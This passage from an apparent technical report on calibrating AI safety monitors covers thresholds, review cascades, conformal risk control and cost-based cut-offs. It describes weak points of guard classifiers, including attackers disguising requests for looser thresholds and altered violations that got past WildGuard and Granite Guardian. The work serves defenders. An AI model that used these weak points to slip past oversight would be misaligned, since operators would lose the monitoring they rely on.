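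Setting a separate threshold for each subject takes a lot of data. If a monitor raises no false alarms on *n* harmless texts, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless texts per subject, with no false alarms. The system also has to recognize the subject, and an attacker might disguise a request to get a looser threshold. Claude Fable 5's wide safety margin for biology was in effect a strict threshold for one subject.

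Some guards don't allow even this much adjustment. Kang and colleagues note that many commercial guards return a verdict but no score. Where a guard's token probabilities can serve as a score, they found no clear evidence that those probabilities are calibrated.

A new threshold also can't fix a score that ranks texts badly. In the data-protection test, Llama Guard 4 apparently flagged safe texts more often than violations. Flagging more texts to catch more violations might mainly add false alarms. Data protection needs a different classifier, or a clearer policy for the classifier to apply.

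Another remedy is to send cases with scores in an uncertain band to a person or a stronger model, as the two-threshold cascades do. When ResponseGuard sent on the half of cases where it was least confident, its error rate on the remaining half was 5.5%, compared with 17.2% on all cases. The half it sent on contained about 84% of its errors, so low confidence was a useful sign of error.

Half is still a very large share to review. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a formula for the smallest share that any system could pass on. If the original error rate is μ and the target is α, the share is at least

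(μ − α) / (1 − α).

With ResponseGuard's figures, this is about 12%. A system could reach that only if every case it passed on was an error, so the gap between 12% and 50% is how much a better confidence score could save.

A single confidence threshold also won't make the monitor equally reliable on all traffic. ResponseGuard was less confident on images on average, so more of them went to review, but the error rate among the cases it kept was still 8.4% for images, compared with 4.1% for text. An operator who needs the same error rate for both would have to send a larger share of the images to review.

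Builders who combine scores need to recalibrate the result. Suppose violations and harmless texts are equally common in the calibration data, and two well-calibrated checkers with independent errors each give a text a 90% chance of being a violation. The average is 90%, but the two scores together imply odds of 81 to 1, or about 99%. If the checkers always make the same errors, the second adds no information and 90% is correct. Builders can't tell from the scores alone which case applies, so they have to fit the recalibration on labelled texts that they did not use to choose the weights, and then set the threshold.

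The builders also have to correct for the base rate, which Saka's fused estimates got wrong. Moving from balanced data to traffic with one violation in 1,000 texts requires subtracting about 6.9 from the log-odds, so a score of 99% becomes about 9%. A single temperature can't make this correction because it only rescales the log-odds around zero. The correction assumes that violations and harmless texts each look the same in the traffic as in the balanced data, and that only their proportions differ.

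### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control sets a threshold with a statistical guarantee. The operator chooses a maximum error rate, and the method searches for the loosest threshold that can be shown to stay within it. Kotte's June 2026 study tested it on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. An operator could adapt the procedure to limit a monitor's miss rate.

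1. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, α, and the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, δ.
2. Score *n* labelled violations that nobody used to train the scorer or fit its weights.
3. Starting from the strictest threshold, work out the share of these violations that would pass, and add a margin of √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*).
4. If the total is no more than α, loosen the threshold one step and repeat. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that succeeded.

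Suppose α and δ are both 10% and there are 500 labelled violations, which makes the margin about 5.5 percentage points. A threshold that lets 10 violations pass has a miss rate of 2%. Adding the margin gives 7.5%, which is below α, so the threshold succeeds. If the next threshold lets 25 pass, its total is 10.5%, so the operator keeps the previous one. With only 100 labelled violations, the margin would be about 12 points, and even a threshold that caught every violation would fail.

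The operator also has to choose which error rate to limit. Kotte limits the error rate among the answers that a system gives. For a monitor, the equivalent is the share of violations among the texts it allows. If violations make up 0.1% of traffic, a monitor that allowed everything would meet a limit of 1%. Limiting the miss rate, which is the share of violations that the monitor allows, avoids this problem. It doesn't limit false positives, so the operator has to measure those separately.

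The guarantee holds only if the calibration cases and future cases are independent draws from the same source. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, the error rate exceeded its target in 14 of 16 trials. These trials were hard because the target was 10% and every new dataset had an original error rate of at least 40%. But the method gave no warning that its guarantee no longer applied.

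Attackers deliberately break the same assumption. Kang and colleagues took violations that five leading guards had all caught and added text designed to get them past the guards. On average, the altered versions got past WildGuard 20% of the time and past Granite Guardian 5B 93% of the time. A threshold calibrated on the original violations would carry no guarantee for the altered versions.

Kotte also tested whether fusion makes a guarantee easier to obtain. He used logistic regression to combine several measures of a model's confidence, such as token probabilities and how often repeated answers agreed. The fused score had a higher AUROC than the single scores in 23 of 34 settings, but the average gain was only 0.004. The largest gain was 0.062, and the largest loss, in a setting with little data, was 0.154.

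In Kotte's results, the fused score certified only settings that one of the individual scores had already certified. In the two cases where it earned a certificate under the method's most powerful test, it reduced the share of withheld answers by about 1.9 percentage points. Kotte fused several measures of confidence, not a quality score and an alignment score, but his result still gives builders reason to doubt that a slightly better ranking will yield a safer threshold.

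### Thresholds set by cost

Conformal risk control leaves the operator to decide what miss rate is acceptable. The operator can decide by weighing the harm of a false positive, *F*, against the harm of a miss, *M*, and using the cut-off *F* / (*F* + *M*) from the discussion of Claude Fable 5. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive, the monitor should block any text with more than a 1% chance of being a violation. The table applies this to the million exchanges, with the same normally distributed log-odds as before. The total counts each false positive as 1 and each miss as 99.

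| Threshold | False positives | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate of 1% | 9,990 | 50 | 14,940 |
| Probability of violation above 1% | about 5,110 | about 80 | about 13,060 |
| False-positive rate of 0.05% | about 500 | about 248 | about 25,050 |
| Above 1%, with probabilities from balanced data | about 203,500 | about 1 | about 203,600 |

The cost rule gives the lowest total, although only about 15% of the texts it blocks are violations. The threshold with 60% precision gives a total nearly twice as high because it misses three times as many violations. So high precision is not a sensible goal in itself when misses are much worse than false positives.

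The last row shows why the rule needs calibrated probabilities. It uses the same scorer and the same 1% cut-off, but the operator has forgotten to correct for the base rate. The monitor blocks about a fifth of all harmless traffic, even though it ranks traffic exactly as well as before. Scores that are nearly all 0 or 1 cause a different problem. Almost any cut-off between them gives the same decisions, so the costs have no influence.

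The people responsible for the monitor also have to agree on how much worse a miss is than a false positive. Suppose the safety staff think it is 999 times as bad and the product staff think it is 49 times as bad. Their cut-offs for flagging a text would then be 0.1% and 2%. They would disagree about whether to flag a text with a 1% chance of being a violation even if they fully trusted that estimate, so more labelled data could not settle the disagreement.

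The harm from a mistake also varies by subject. Even a scorer with perfectly calibrated probabilities would need a much higher cut-off for a rule about tone than for one about bioweapons, where a miss is far worse.
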